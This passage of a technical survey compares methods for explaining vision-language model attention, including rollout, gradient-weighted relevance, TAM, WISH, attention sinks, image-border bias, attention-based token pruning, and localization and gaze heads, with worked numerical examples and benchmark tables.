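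Suppose that in layer 1, patch B puts a weight of 0.4 on patch A and 0.6 on itself, while patch A and the word attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the word puts 0.6 on B, 0.2 on A and 0.2 on itself, so the layer 2 heatmap shows A with a third as much weight as B. Averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix leaves the word with 0.3 on B and 0.1 on A, and B with 0.2 on A and 0.8 on itself. Multiplying the two averaged matrices gives the word a weight of 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16 on A and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on B. Patch A then has two thirds as much weight as B, because part of B's representation after layer 1 came from A.

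Rollout assumes that tokens combine linearly in proportion to the attention weights, as the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) points out. It therefore ignores value vectors, and it counts the word's existing vector as half the total in every layer, whatever its real share. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats the result as a description of the attention weights, not of how the model's vectors change.

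Rollout also gives the same map no matter which output is being explained (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026)). *AtMan* (2023) reports that in a generative model, most of the rolled-out weight accumulated on the last two image patches, perhaps because tokens can't attend to later ones. Attention flow, a related method by Abnar and Zuidema, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token. Its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and 576 to the fourth power is about 110 billion, so it is impractical for VLMs.

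### Weighting attention by gradients

A map for a particular word needs some measure of what helps that word. Before the final softmax, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The gradient G_j is the rate at which the word's logit would change if the weight on patch j rose slightly while the other weights stayed the same. Since the head's output is the sum of the weights times the value vectors,

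G_j = g · v_j

where g is the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output. Multiplying by the weight gives g · (w_j v_j), which is the part of the patch's contribution that pushes the logit up or down. A patch with a very short value vector, like patch 1 in the example, gets a small gradient. Weight times gradient therefore takes both the length and the direction of the value vector into account.

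Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined gradients with the idea behind rollout, for models that handle images and text. In a version for current VLMs, the method multiplies each weight by its gradient, adds up the heads of a layer and sets negative totals to zero. Calling the result Ā, it updates a table of relevance R layer by layer, starting from the identity matrix:

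R_new = R_old + Ā R_old

The map consists of the patch entries in the final table's row for the position that predicts the word. Unlike rollout, this method gives a different map for each word. But a gradient describes small changes and may not predict what happens when a weight drops to zero. Setting negative totals to zero also discards any evidence against the word, and multiplying through the layers still assumes that content mixes in proportion to these numbers.

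### Token activation maps

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, dropped attention weights from the map altogether. To predict a word, a VLM takes the dot product of its last vector with a learned vector for each vocabulary token. Their method, TAM, takes the same dot product between the word's vector and the final-layer vector of each patch, and keeps the positive results. It then makes two corrections:

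- It subtracts a weighted average of the maps of earlier tokens, giving more weight to tokens more closely related to the current one. When a caption mentions a plate and then a fork, the uncorrected map for "fork" also lights up the plate.
- It smooths the map with a filter over 3 by 3 patches, which removes isolated bright patches.

On captions that the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL wrote for COCO photographs, TAM's maps had an average IoU of 27.4 percent with the masks of the named objects, compared with 8.2 percent for raw attention and 5.7 percent for rollout. TAM's uncorrected map scored 21.2 percent, and most of the gain over it came from smoothing. The smoothing filter alone raised the score to 24.8 percent, and the subtraction alone raised it to 22.4 percent.

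These scores measure plausibility. Li and colleagues chose not to test faithfulness because hiding parts of the image changes the text that the model generates. Caution is also warranted because the final-layer patch vectors can't affect the predicted word when the image comes before the text. The model predicts the word from the final-layer vector at the last text position, and no later computation uses the final-layer patch vectors. At best, they resemble the earlier patch vectors that did affect the word.

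TAM assumes that words like "is", "and" and "the" should have empty maps, and its evaluation gives higher scores to methods that leave them blank. Raw attention scored 92.9 percent on that part of the test, against 68.4 for TAM, because it highlighted few patches for any word.

### Estimating the effect of a knockout

An attention knockout directly tests whether a head's attention matters. It sets the scores of chosen patches to minus infinity, so their weights become zero, and measures how far the word's logit falls. Doing this for every head and word is slow. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) derives an estimate that needs no knockouts.

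Let B be the total weight on the blocked patches. The softmax makes the remaining weights sum to 1 again, so each remaining weight w_k becomes w_k / (1 − B). To first order, the fall in the logit is the sum, over all keys, of each key's gradient times the weight it lost. Blocked patches lose everything, and the other keys gain:

fall ≈ Σ_blocked w_j G_j − B / (1 − B) × Σ_rest w_k G_k

Now let Ḡ be the average gradient over all the keys, weighted by attention: Ḡ = Σ_all w_k G_k. The last sum in the estimate is then Ḡ minus the sum over the blocked patches. Substituting and collecting terms gives

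fall ≈ Σ_blocked w_j (G_j − Ḡ) / (1 − B)

The gradient is centered by subtracting Ḡ because blocked weight moves to the other keys, where it also affects the logit. The denominator corrects for Ḡ including the blocked patches themselves. The estimate equals B times the difference between the average gradient of the blocked patches and that of the remaining keys.

For example, suppose a head has three keys:

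| Key | Weight | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Patch 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Earlier text token | 0.5 | 2 |

The attention-weighted mean gradient Ḡ is 2.4 in this example. Blocking patch 1 lowers the logit by an estimated 0.3 × (4 − 2.4) / 0.7 = 0.69, whereas weight times gradient gives 1.2. For patch 2, the estimated fall is 0.2 × (1 − 2.4) / 0.8 = −0.35, which means the logit rises. Patch 2 has a positive gradient, but blocking it moves its weight to the other keys, whose average gradient is higher.

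The estimate would be exact if the logit were linear in the weights. To test the estimate, Wahba and colleagues ran exact knockouts for about 1,000 object words in each of six VLMs. They computed the rank correlation between estimated and exact effects across all heads for each word, and the median was at least 0.999 in every model. In large batches, the exact knockouts took about 11 to 13 times as long as the estimate.

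WISH uses the estimate to choose heads. For each head, it blocks only the patches whose terms are positive, because the background could otherwise cancel support from the object. It ranks all the heads by score and keeps those before the scores level off. On average, this leaves 57 to 100 of more than 1,000 heads, depending on the model and the data. It then takes the positive gradients from each chosen head, smooths them, and combines them across heads with a weighted median.

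The final WISH map contains gradients but no attention weights, to avoid attention sinks. Since the gradient G_j depends on the patch's value vector and not on its weight, a patch can be bright even if the head put almost no weight on it. The map shows where attention would help the model produce the word, in heads whose attention did help.

Wahba and colleagues measure each head's effect on a logit computed from its own layer, as if that layer were the last. When they instead ranked heads by their exact effect on the model's final probability, the overlap between the maps and the objects fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. Their explanation is that the final probability doesn't necessarily show where a head reads its evidence. But the layer's own logit isn't the model's output, and later layers may undo a head's effect.

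WISH's heads affect the final output when they are blocked together. Cutting them off from the image lowered the log-probability of the object word by 0.21 to 0.88 on photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with outlines for 20 classes of object, and by 0.53 to 1.75 on COCO. Blocking random sets of the same number of heads changed it by at most 0.04. Blocking heads chosen for the weight they put on the image, or on the true outline of the object, had at most 37 percent of the effect of blocking WISH's heads.

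### Raw attention against the repaired maps

The WISH paper compares seven kinds of map on the same words from six VLMs. In its deletion test, the researchers replace the cells that a map ranks highest with the average pixel value, in steps up to 90 percent of the image, and record how far the word's log-probability falls. The score is the area under that curve, so higher is better. The results for object words on PASCAL VOC are:

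| Deletion score | Raw attention | Gradient-weighted relevance | TAM | WISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 1.99 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.91 | 1.76 | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| GLM-4.6V | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| BakLLaVA | 2.63 | 2.56 | 3.01 | 3.36 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 1.51 | 1.37 | 1.51 | 1.98 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 | 1.32 | 1.16 | 1.61 | 1.91 |

Raw attention here is the attention weight averaged over heads and summed over layers. WISH did best in every model, but the other corrections to raw attention were less reliable. The gradient-weighted relevance of Chefer, Gur and Wolf did worse than raw attention in five of the six models, and TAM did no better than raw attention in two of them.

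The second comparison uses the IoU between each map and the mask of the named object, in percent:

| Overlap with the object | Raw attention | Gradient-weighted relevance | TAM | WISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 | 6.6 | 21.8 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11.2 | 18.3 | 49.8 | 50.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 13.4 | 10.5 | 14.9 | 22.9 |
| BakLLaVA | 21.7 | 21.7 | 43.4 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 22.9 | 15.2 | 21.4 | 33.2 |
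| LLaVA-OneVision-2 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 23.2 | 32.4 |

Raw attention scores much worse on this test, partly because of the shape of its maps. The test turns each map into a mask with an automatic cutoff, so a map with a few sharp peaks covers little of the object even if the peaks are in the right place. On the share of the map's total that falls inside the object, raw attention came within about two and a half percentage points of WISH in four of the models, and was slightly ahead in GLM-4.6V (29.7 against 29.4 percent). TAM beat WISH on this measure in LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA.

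Maps made by applying WISH's recipe to randomly chosen heads also had a higher average IoU than raw attention maps (17.4 percent versus 16.0 percent). However, they scored lower on deletion, with 1.05 compared with 1.61 for raw attention. Smoothing and filtering can therefore make a map more plausible even though it marks regions that matter less to the word.

Outside PASCAL VOC, the lead of WISH was less consistent:

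- When the models answered questions about photographs, raw attention scored 0.71 on deletion in LLaVA-OneVision-2 and WISH 0.70. In GLM-4.6V they scored 1.09 and 1.11, and Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, beat both with 1.32.
- When the target was the class name of an ImageNet photograph, raw attention scored 2.12 in BakLLaVA and WISH 2.14.
- DEX-AR, a method that combines the attention gradients of all the heads, beat WISH on ImageNet deletion in three models.

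Wahba and colleagues also compared WISH with EAGLE on 150 photographs. EAGLE finds important regions by hiding and revealing parts of the image. Its brightest point fell inside the object more often than WISH's in five of the six models. In the four newest models, WISH's brightest point was inside the object for 22 to 39 percent of the words, compared with 68 to 77 percent for EAGLE. WISH covered the objects more completely and needed far less computation, since EAGLE runs the model about 4,100 times per word.

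### Maps that mark the noun to come

For a caption describing a woman in a green vest leading a horse, the WISH map for the opening "A" highlights the woman, and the map for the "a" before "horse" highlights the horse, which the model has not yet named. Wahba and colleagues call this look-ahead grounding.

They tested it on 2,984 nouns in captions that name at least two objects. For each noun, they took the map for the word that introduces it, such as "a", "on" or "three", hid the region that ranked highest in that map, and measured how far the noun's log-probability fell. They then subtracted the average fall from hiding the regions for the caption's other function words, so a method that gives every word the same map scores zero. WISH scored 0.52 and raw attention 0.34. All seven methods scored above zero, which means that hiding the region for the introducing word lowered the noun's log-probability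 more than hiding the regions for the other function words did.

The maps also overlapped the upcoming object more than the other objects in the caption, but by only 2.7 percentage points for WISH and 0.7 for raw attention. The effect varied between models. In LLaVA-1.5, WISH scored only 0.19 on the hiding test, lower than raw attention.

Look-ahead grounding conflicts with TAM's assumption that the map for "the" should be empty. A model has to choose between "a", "an" and "three" before it writes the noun, and the choice depends on what the noun will be. Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system likewise put weight on the noun when it chose a French article. A map for "a" that marks the horse can therefore be faithful, even though it is implausible as correspondence because the word refers to nothing by itself. A test that rewards blank maps for such words would count it as an error.

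## Where the weight lands: sinks, image borders and patches that hold more than their own pixels

An attention map shows each patch's weight at the patch's position in the image, but the weight applies to a vector that can hold information from anywhere in the image.

Patches start to mix in the image encoder, where every patch attends to every other patch in each layer. If a patch of sky attends to a patch that shows a dog, some of the dog patch's content ends up in the sky patch's vector. A word that later attends to the sky patch may then pick up something about the dog, even though the heatmap marks the sky.

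The patches therefore reach the language model already processed. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, looked at the patch vectors that enter the language model of PaliGemma, a small VLM. A patch's nearest neighbors were already patches with related content, whereas a word's nearest neighbors were mostly variant spellings. They picked the patches by hand, so this is a weak test. They also copied patch vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, which hardly changed the output. But the model has only 18 layers, so few were left in which a changed patch could matter.

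### High-norm patches and registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found an extreme case of this mixing. In DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, about 2 percent of the patch vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These long vectors mostly belonged to patches in uniform background that closely resembled their neighbors. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, only in the larger models, and only after a third of the training.

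To see what such a vector contains, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to read different facts from a single patch vector:

| Read from one patch vector | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Its position in the image (percent correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Its original pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet class of the image (percent correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 |
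| Type of aircraft in the image (percent correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Model of car in the image (percent correct) | 10.8 | 85.2 |

The vector for a high-norm patch of empty background holds little information about the patch's own pixels but much about what the whole image shows. Darcet and colleagues think the encoder learns to recognize patches with redundant content and reuses their vectors to store information about the whole image.

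*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) adds a few learned vectors, called registers, to the encoder's input and discards them at the end. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. For one encoder, a method that finds objects from the patch vectors then located 55.4 percent of objects on one collection of photographs, up from 35.3 percent. For OpenCLIP, which is trained on images with captions and so is closer to the encoders in VLMs, the figure fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 percent. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm patches to a small set of neurons and adds registers to a finished model without retraining it. In VLMs, this improved the match between the text and the relevant image regions.

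The high-norm patches also attract attention from the text. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, found three to five of them per image in LLaVA-1.5-7B. While the model wrote its answer, each received 1.13 percent of the attention on average, against 0.15 percent for an ordinary patch. They then passed patch vectors through the language model in isolation and read off the words it predicted. For 300 images of cats, the high-norm patches often gave words related to cats, and the other patches gave them much less often.

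### Whether an object's information stays in place

If background patches store a summary of the image, a VLM might answer mainly from them. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5. They took photographs with one small object covering 2 to 4 percent of the image, and replaced chosen patch vectors with an average vector just before the language model. The table shows how often a correct identification of the object became wrong, in percent:

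| Vectors replaced | Average number | Describing the image | "Is there a …?" | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's patches | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object's patches and their neighbors | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| High-norm patches | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Patches chosen by a gradient method | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random patches | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The information was mostly at or near the object. The high-norm patches hardly mattered, and 40 random patches mattered even less. The percentages for the first two tasks are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they probably come from only about 40 images. However, a second model, LLaVA-Phi, gave the same pattern.

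Replacing only the object's own patches left most identifications intact, and also replacing a ring of neighboring patches at least doubled the number lost. Part of the object's information had probably moved to the patches around it, so a bright patch just outside an object's outline isn't necessarily a mistake. Neo and colleagues also kept only images in which the model failed after they covered the object's pixels with noise. That is a sensible control for guessing from context, but it excludes images in which the model could have identified the object from its surroundings alone.

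*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated this kind of replacement in three VLMs and again found that the models rely on an object's patches for both naming and locating it, but more for locating it.

These findings are compatible with those of Luo and colleagues because the tasks differ. Luo and colleagues gave the language model either only the high-norm patches or only the others, for 600 questions. With only the high-norm patches, the model did well on questions about simple images as a whole. On questions about details in complex images, it did better with only the other patches. A summary held in the high-norm patches may well leave out something that covers 3 percent of the photograph.

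Neo and colleagues also used attention knockout to block the links from the object and its neighbors to the last position, where the model predicts its answer. When they blocked these links in every layer, the model kept 67 percent of its accuracy. Some information about the object must therefore travel through other tokens first, and an attention map from the last position does not show that route.

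### Visual attention sinks

Some patches receive high weight whatever the word. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, call them visual attention sinks. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same background patches were bright for "knife" and for "cup". Kang and colleagues found that the vectors of these patches had extremely large values in two particular entries, numbers 1415 and 2533, which are also the entries where the start token of the text has its extreme values. They turned this into a test. For a vector x with D entries, they compute

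φ(x) = max(|x_1415|, |x_2533|) / √(Σ_d x_d² / D)

and count the patch as a sink if φ is at least 20. In other words, one of the two entries must be at least 20 times as large as a typical entry. Other language models have other entries. Sinks appear from about layer 2 and persist to the last layer.

In PASCAL VOC photographs, 90.5 percent of sinks lay in the background, but so did 82.9 percent of all patches. Sinks are therefore only moderately more likely than patches in general to fall in the background. Some fall on objects, where a heatmap would look right by accident.

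When Kang and colleagues blocked attention from the text to the sinks, the model's performance hardly changed, but blocking attention to the same number of random patches lowered it significantly. The sinks have short value vectors, like the separator tokens in BERT.

Kang and colleagues then tried to use the wasted weight. Their method picks heads that attend to the image and put most of that attention on patches that aren't sinks. In those heads it takes 60 percent of the weight on all sinks, including the start token, and divides it among the non-sink patches in proportion to the weight they already have. Suppose a head's weights are 0.45 on the start token, 0.05 on a sink patch, 0.20 on a dog, 0.05 on grass and 0.25 on the question. The method takes 0.30 from the two sinks and raises the dog to 0.44 and the grass to 0.11.

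| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | with redistribution | Qwen2-VL-7B | with redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, general questions | 78.5 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| GQA, questions about objects and relations | 62.0 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| VizWiz, photographs by blind users | 50.0 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| MMVP, fine visual distinctions | 3.3 | 9.3 | 52.1 | 55.6 |

Accuracy rose in every case, but usually only slightly. The choice of heads is essential, because when Kang and colleagues redistributed the weight in all heads, the model could no longer produce answers and scored 0.0 on every benchmark they tried. The model evidently depends on many heads keeping their weight on the sinks.

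### Why the weight has to go somewhere

The softmax makes every head put its weight somewhere, even when no patch is relevant. Suppose a word scores 0 with all 576 patches and there are no other keys. Each patch then gets 1/576 of the weight, and the head adds the average of their value vectors, which is noise, to the word.

A start token that scores 10 with every query solves the problem. The exponential of 10 is 22,026, so the start token gets 22,026 / (22,026 + 576), or 97 percent of the weight. If its value vector is short, the head adds almost nothing. When a relevant patch appears with a score of 12, it gets 88 percent and the start token drops to 12 percent. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports the same effect in language models trained with a dedicated sink token, which send their surplus attention there in all layers and less of it to the other tokens at the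 beginning of the text.

If one patch of sky also scores 10 with every query, it and the start token each get 49 percent of the attention. An attention map that leaves out the text and renormalizes then shows the sky patch with 97 percent of the image's weight, although the head has not matched the query to anything in the image.

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on V\*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs, with boxes around the object in question. They counted a patch as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the average attention per patch. Seven of the ten models had substantial sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four patches per image received 66 percent of the attention on the image in the layer where sinks were strongest.

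In all seven models, sinks were the patches whose keys pointed in the same direction as the key of the text's own sink, after subtracting the average patch key from both. The size of the patch vector, which is close to the measure earlier studies used, identified sinks in some model families but not in others. Zhang and colleagues also edited keys in four of the models and showed that this alignment causes the high weight. Removing the shared direction from a sink's key cut its share of the attention to zero, and giving eight random patches the text sink's key gave them 91 to 97 percent of the image's attention.

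Whether sinks form seems to depend on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models, and sinks held 2 percent of the image's attention in one and 24 percent in the other. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that LLaVA has both sinks inherited from the encoder and sinks that form in the language model, with extreme values in different vector entries. Kang and colleagues' test checks only the entries where the language model's sinks have extreme values, so it may treat the encoder's sinks as ordinary patches.

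Zhang and colleagues then removed the sinks' alignment throughout each model and compared the maps before and after:

| | Largest share of image attention on one patch | Brightest patch inside the box, percent of images | Text sink's share of all attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.25 → 0.04 | 0 → 47 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.24 → 0.05 | 0 → 41 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.34 → 0.05 | 0 → 72 | 0.44 → 0.65 |
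| Pixtral-12B | 0.57 → 0.02 | 0 → 16 | 0.40 → 0.51 |

The freed weight went back to the text sink, and the object received no more attention than before. The object became the brightest patch only because the sink patches no longer outranked it. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. *VisiPruner* (2025) gives an example with similar numbers, where removing the sink patches freed a weight of 0.053 and the text sinks gained 0.051.

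When Zhang and colleagues forced the freed weight onto the image instead, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy didn't improve. Kang and colleagues got more encouraging results, but they used different models and benchmarks and changed only selected heads.

The three Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers can attend only to a limited range of recent tokens, so the text sink is often outside that range. Patches then take its place, but their value vectors are of ordinary size, and removing these patches changed the output considerably. A patch that looks like a sink can therefore still matter to the answer.

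### The border of the image

Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, measured where attention falls on average in four VLMs. They ran the models on 1,800 images with questions, recorded the attention each patch received from the generated tokens in every layer and head, and renormalized it within the image. They then computed enrichment, which is a set of patches' share of the attention divided by its share of the patches. An enrichment of 1 means that the set receives attention in proportion to its size. On a 16 by 16 grid, for example, 60 of the 256 patches (23 percent) lie on the border, so if they receive 28 percent of the attention, their enrichment is about 1.2.

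| | Border | Everything else | Most enriched patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | Top left corner, 6.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | Bottom left corner, 2.29 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | Top right corner, 7.79 |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | Top right corner, 3.86 |
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.53 | 1.14 | Not on the border, 1.87 |

The last row uses boxes that people drew around the regions needed to answer each question. These regions fell on the border about half as often as they would if they were spread evenly across the image. All four models attended to the border more than to the rest, and the most favored patch was always a corner.

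Berger and colleagues present this as another way of describing earlier findings about background patches and sinks, and as an extension of findings that LLaVA favors the lower part of the image. They also call the bright corners sinks. That fits, but they didn't test whether the corner patches have sink-like keys. The averages also can't separate the effect of position from the effect of content, because corners of photographs usually show background, where sinks are somewhat more common anyway.

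Moving attention toward the center of the image does not by itself improve performance. When Berger and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward for attending to a fixed central rectangle, it averaged 63.4 on 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for the same training without that reward. Rewarding attention to the objects named in the model's own reasoning gave an average of 64.3.

### Pruning as a practical test

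Many methods for speeding up VLMs use attention weights to choose which patches to discard. If the weights marked what the answer needs, discarding low-weight patches would do little harm. FastV, the method from *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, ranks patches by attention in an early layer and removes the lowest-ranked from all later layers. One reason to expect this to work is that image tokens receive little attention. In the deeper layers, a system-prompt token received on average 472 times as much attention as an image token.

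Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, measured the cost on LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping 128 of the 576 patches:

| | All patches | FastV | FastV with corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 63.1 | 59.6 | 62.5 |
| POPE, whether an object is present | 85.9 | 72.0 | 83.1 |
| VQAv2 | 78.5 | 73.2 | 76.6 |
| ScienceQA, school science questions | 66.8 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

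Discarding 78 percent of the patches lowered scores by only 3.5 points on average, but by almost 14 points on POPE, where a question often concerns one small object. ScienceQA scores went up, so that benchmark is nearly useless for judging whether the right patches were kept.

Zhao and colleagues found that the weights were biased in two ways. First, they rise with a patch's place in the sequence, which runs row by row from the top of the image to the bottom. Averaged over many images, the weight follows the curve

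f(x) = μ e^(σx)

where x runs from 0 for the first patch to 1 for the last. For FastV on VQAv2, σ was 0.91, which means that the last patch gets e^0.91, or about 2.5 times, the weight of the first, whatever the images show. Keeping only the top 128 patches exaggerates the difference. The corresponding σ for how often a patch survives was 2.56, a ratio of about 13. Second, LLaVA pads images that aren't square, and the blank padding patches often have high weights and the extreme vector entries typical of sinks.

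The correction divides each weight by f(x) and sets the weights of padding patches to zero. It recovered 2.9 of the 3.5 points and helped all six attention-based pruning methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. On three benchmarks where they tested the two steps separately, the position correction added 2.0 points, the padding correction 2.2, and both together only 2.6. The gains overlap, probably because much of the padding lies at the bottom of the image. Filling the padding with noise or a mirror image barely helped, and with the mirror image the sinks moved to background areas inside the picture.

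*SinkPruner* (2026) removes the sinks before pruning and reports that LLaVA-1.5 keeps 96.5 percent of its performance with 88.9 percent of the patches removed, leaving 64.

Pruning is a weaker test of the weights than it appears. FastV discards patches only after the encoder and the first layers of the language model have processed them, so the remaining patches hold some of their information. The result also depends on the layer at which pruning happens. On TextVQA, which asks about text in images, FastV scored 56.9 when it pruned after layer 2 and 58.0 after layer 16, against 58.2 with all patches. By layer 16 the model relies less on the patches, so even a poor ranking does little harm.

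### Reading a bright patch in the background

A bright background patch scored higher than the others with this query, in this layer and head. That isn't good evidence that the word refers to the background, or that the model overlooked the object. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, removing the sinks did not change the object's weight, and only the color scale would have hidden it.

The easiest way to check for a sink is to change the word or the question, since a patch that stays bright is probably one. The choice of layer matters because *SAGE* (2026) reports that the early and final layers attend to nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with it. A second check is to divide the map by the average map of many unrelated images, which removes a preference for corners or the bottom rows.

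If the patch gets high attention only for this word, it may hold useful context, such as the grass that makes "frisbee" likely. To find out whether the model uses that context, one has to block attention to the patch and see whether the answer changes. Even if it does, the information may have come from elsewhere in the image, because the encoder may have stored a summary of the scene in that patch. If blocking attention to the patch changes the answer but painting over its pixels and rerunning the encoder doesn't, the patch was probably carrying information from other parts of the image.

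## Attention heads that follow the region being named

Averaging a VLM's attention maps over many heads mostly shows what the heads have in common, such as a sink, and can hide the few heads that attend to the right object. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and a dog covers 20 patches of the image. Three heads put 60 percent of their weight on the dog. Each of the other 997 puts 2 percent on the dog and 10 percent on one sink patch in a corner. In the average, the dog gets 2.2 percent, or about 0.1 percent per patch, while the corner patch gets 10 percent, about 90 times as much as each dog patch. Without the three heads that attend to the dog, its share would only fall to 2.0 percent.

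*Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reported that some heads in early multimodal transformers specialize in linking image and text, although the models as a whole attended more to text. Later work has tried to find such heads in current vision-language models and to learn whether the models use them.

### Localization heads

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, searched ten VLMs for heads whose maps follow a phrase such as "the third banana from the right". They read the weights from the last token of the text, often a full stop, because its vector can draw on the whole phrase. They then applied two criteria to each head:

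- The attention sum is the total weight the head puts on the image. Most heads put very little there. Kang and colleagues set the cutoff where the sorted curve of these sums bends most sharply, which was 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.
- Spatial entropy measures how scattered the map is. The method marks every patch with above-average weight, groups marked patches that touch, and computes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the marked patches. A single group gives 0. Groups of 10, 5 and 5 patches give 1.04.

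Neither criterion uses the correct region to select heads. The study used 1,000 images from RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with phrases that each pick out one object. For each image, it recorded the 10 heads with the lowest entropy among those above the cutoff. The heads recorded most often are the localization heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the top two were both in layer 14. The more often a head was recorded, the better its attention tended to overlap the correct object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

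To get a box, the method smooths the maps of the top three heads, adds them up, applies a cutoff and draws a rectangle around the result. For a mask, it passes the box to the Segment Anything Model, a separate network that outlines objects. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, 86.5 percent of the boxes on RefCOCO's validation set had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the correct box. Ferret-7B, a VLM fine-tuned to output boxes, scored 87.5 percent, and the best earlier method that needed no training scored 65.0 percent. The masks also matched those of a fine-tuned model, though the Segment Anything Model drew the outlines.

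Kang and colleagues tested their selection rule on LLaVA-1.5-13B:

| How the three heads were chosen | Correct boxes, percent | Mask overlap, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention sum | 23.9 | 19.3 |
| Lowest spatial entropy | 31.3 | 25.7 |
| Both criteria, chosen anew for each image | 67.4 | 63.8 |
| Both criteria, the same three heads for every image | 87.2 | 76.1 |

High attention to the image alone is a poor way to identify these heads, as one would expect given attention sinks. A tight cluster of attention in one image is not enough either, since it may be unrelated to the phrase. Averaged over the ten models, mask overlap rose from 64.5 percent with one head to 67.1 percent with three, then fell to 58.9 percent with five.

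These results are good evidence that the attention maps of a few heads are plausible, and much more plausible than the average map over all heads. But Kang and colleagues did not intervene on the heads, so the results don't show whether the models use those heads to answer.

### Gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads whose attention moves when the question moves. They placed six comic panels side by side in one image and asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in the first panel from the left, then the second, and so on. For each question they took the weights from the last token of the prompt and added them up within each panel. Every head then has a table A with six rows for the panel asked about and six columns for the panel attended to. The gaze score is the average of the diagonal:

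gaze score = (A_11 + A_22 + … + A_66) / 6

Gandikota and Bau averaged the tables over 500 strips and did not renormalize the weights within the image. A head that puts 1 percent of its weight on the image, all of it on the correct panel, therefore scores 0.01. A head that spreads 60 percent of its weight evenly over the six panels scores 0.10, and one that puts 45 percent on the correct panel scores 0.45. Most of the model's 1,152 heads scored 0.05 or less, and a few scored above 0.5. They called the 100 highest-scoring heads "gaze heads", and most of these are in layers 20 to 28 of 36.

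When the model described a strip freely, the attention weight of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text. When the prompt asked for the panels in reverse order, the weight moved backward.

To test whether the gaze heads affect the text, Gandikota and Bau steered each one by adding a very large number to its attention scores for every patch in one panel and subtracting it from the scores for patches in the other panels. They then asked the model, "What is the main action or event happening in this comic strip?", which names no panel. A separate language model picked the panel that best matched the answer. The test used 500 new strips with each panel as the target in turn, for a total of 3,000 cases. A random guess would be right 16.7 percent of the time.

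| Heads steered | Gaze heads | Image heads | Localization heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

Image heads are heads with unusually high attention to the image for their layer. Steering 100 gaze heads made the answer describe the chosen panel in 83.1 percent of cases, while steering all 1,152 heads produced gibberish. The three rules give mostly different heads. The top 100 gaze heads and top 100 localization heads have 26 in common, and only 13 heads are on all three lists.

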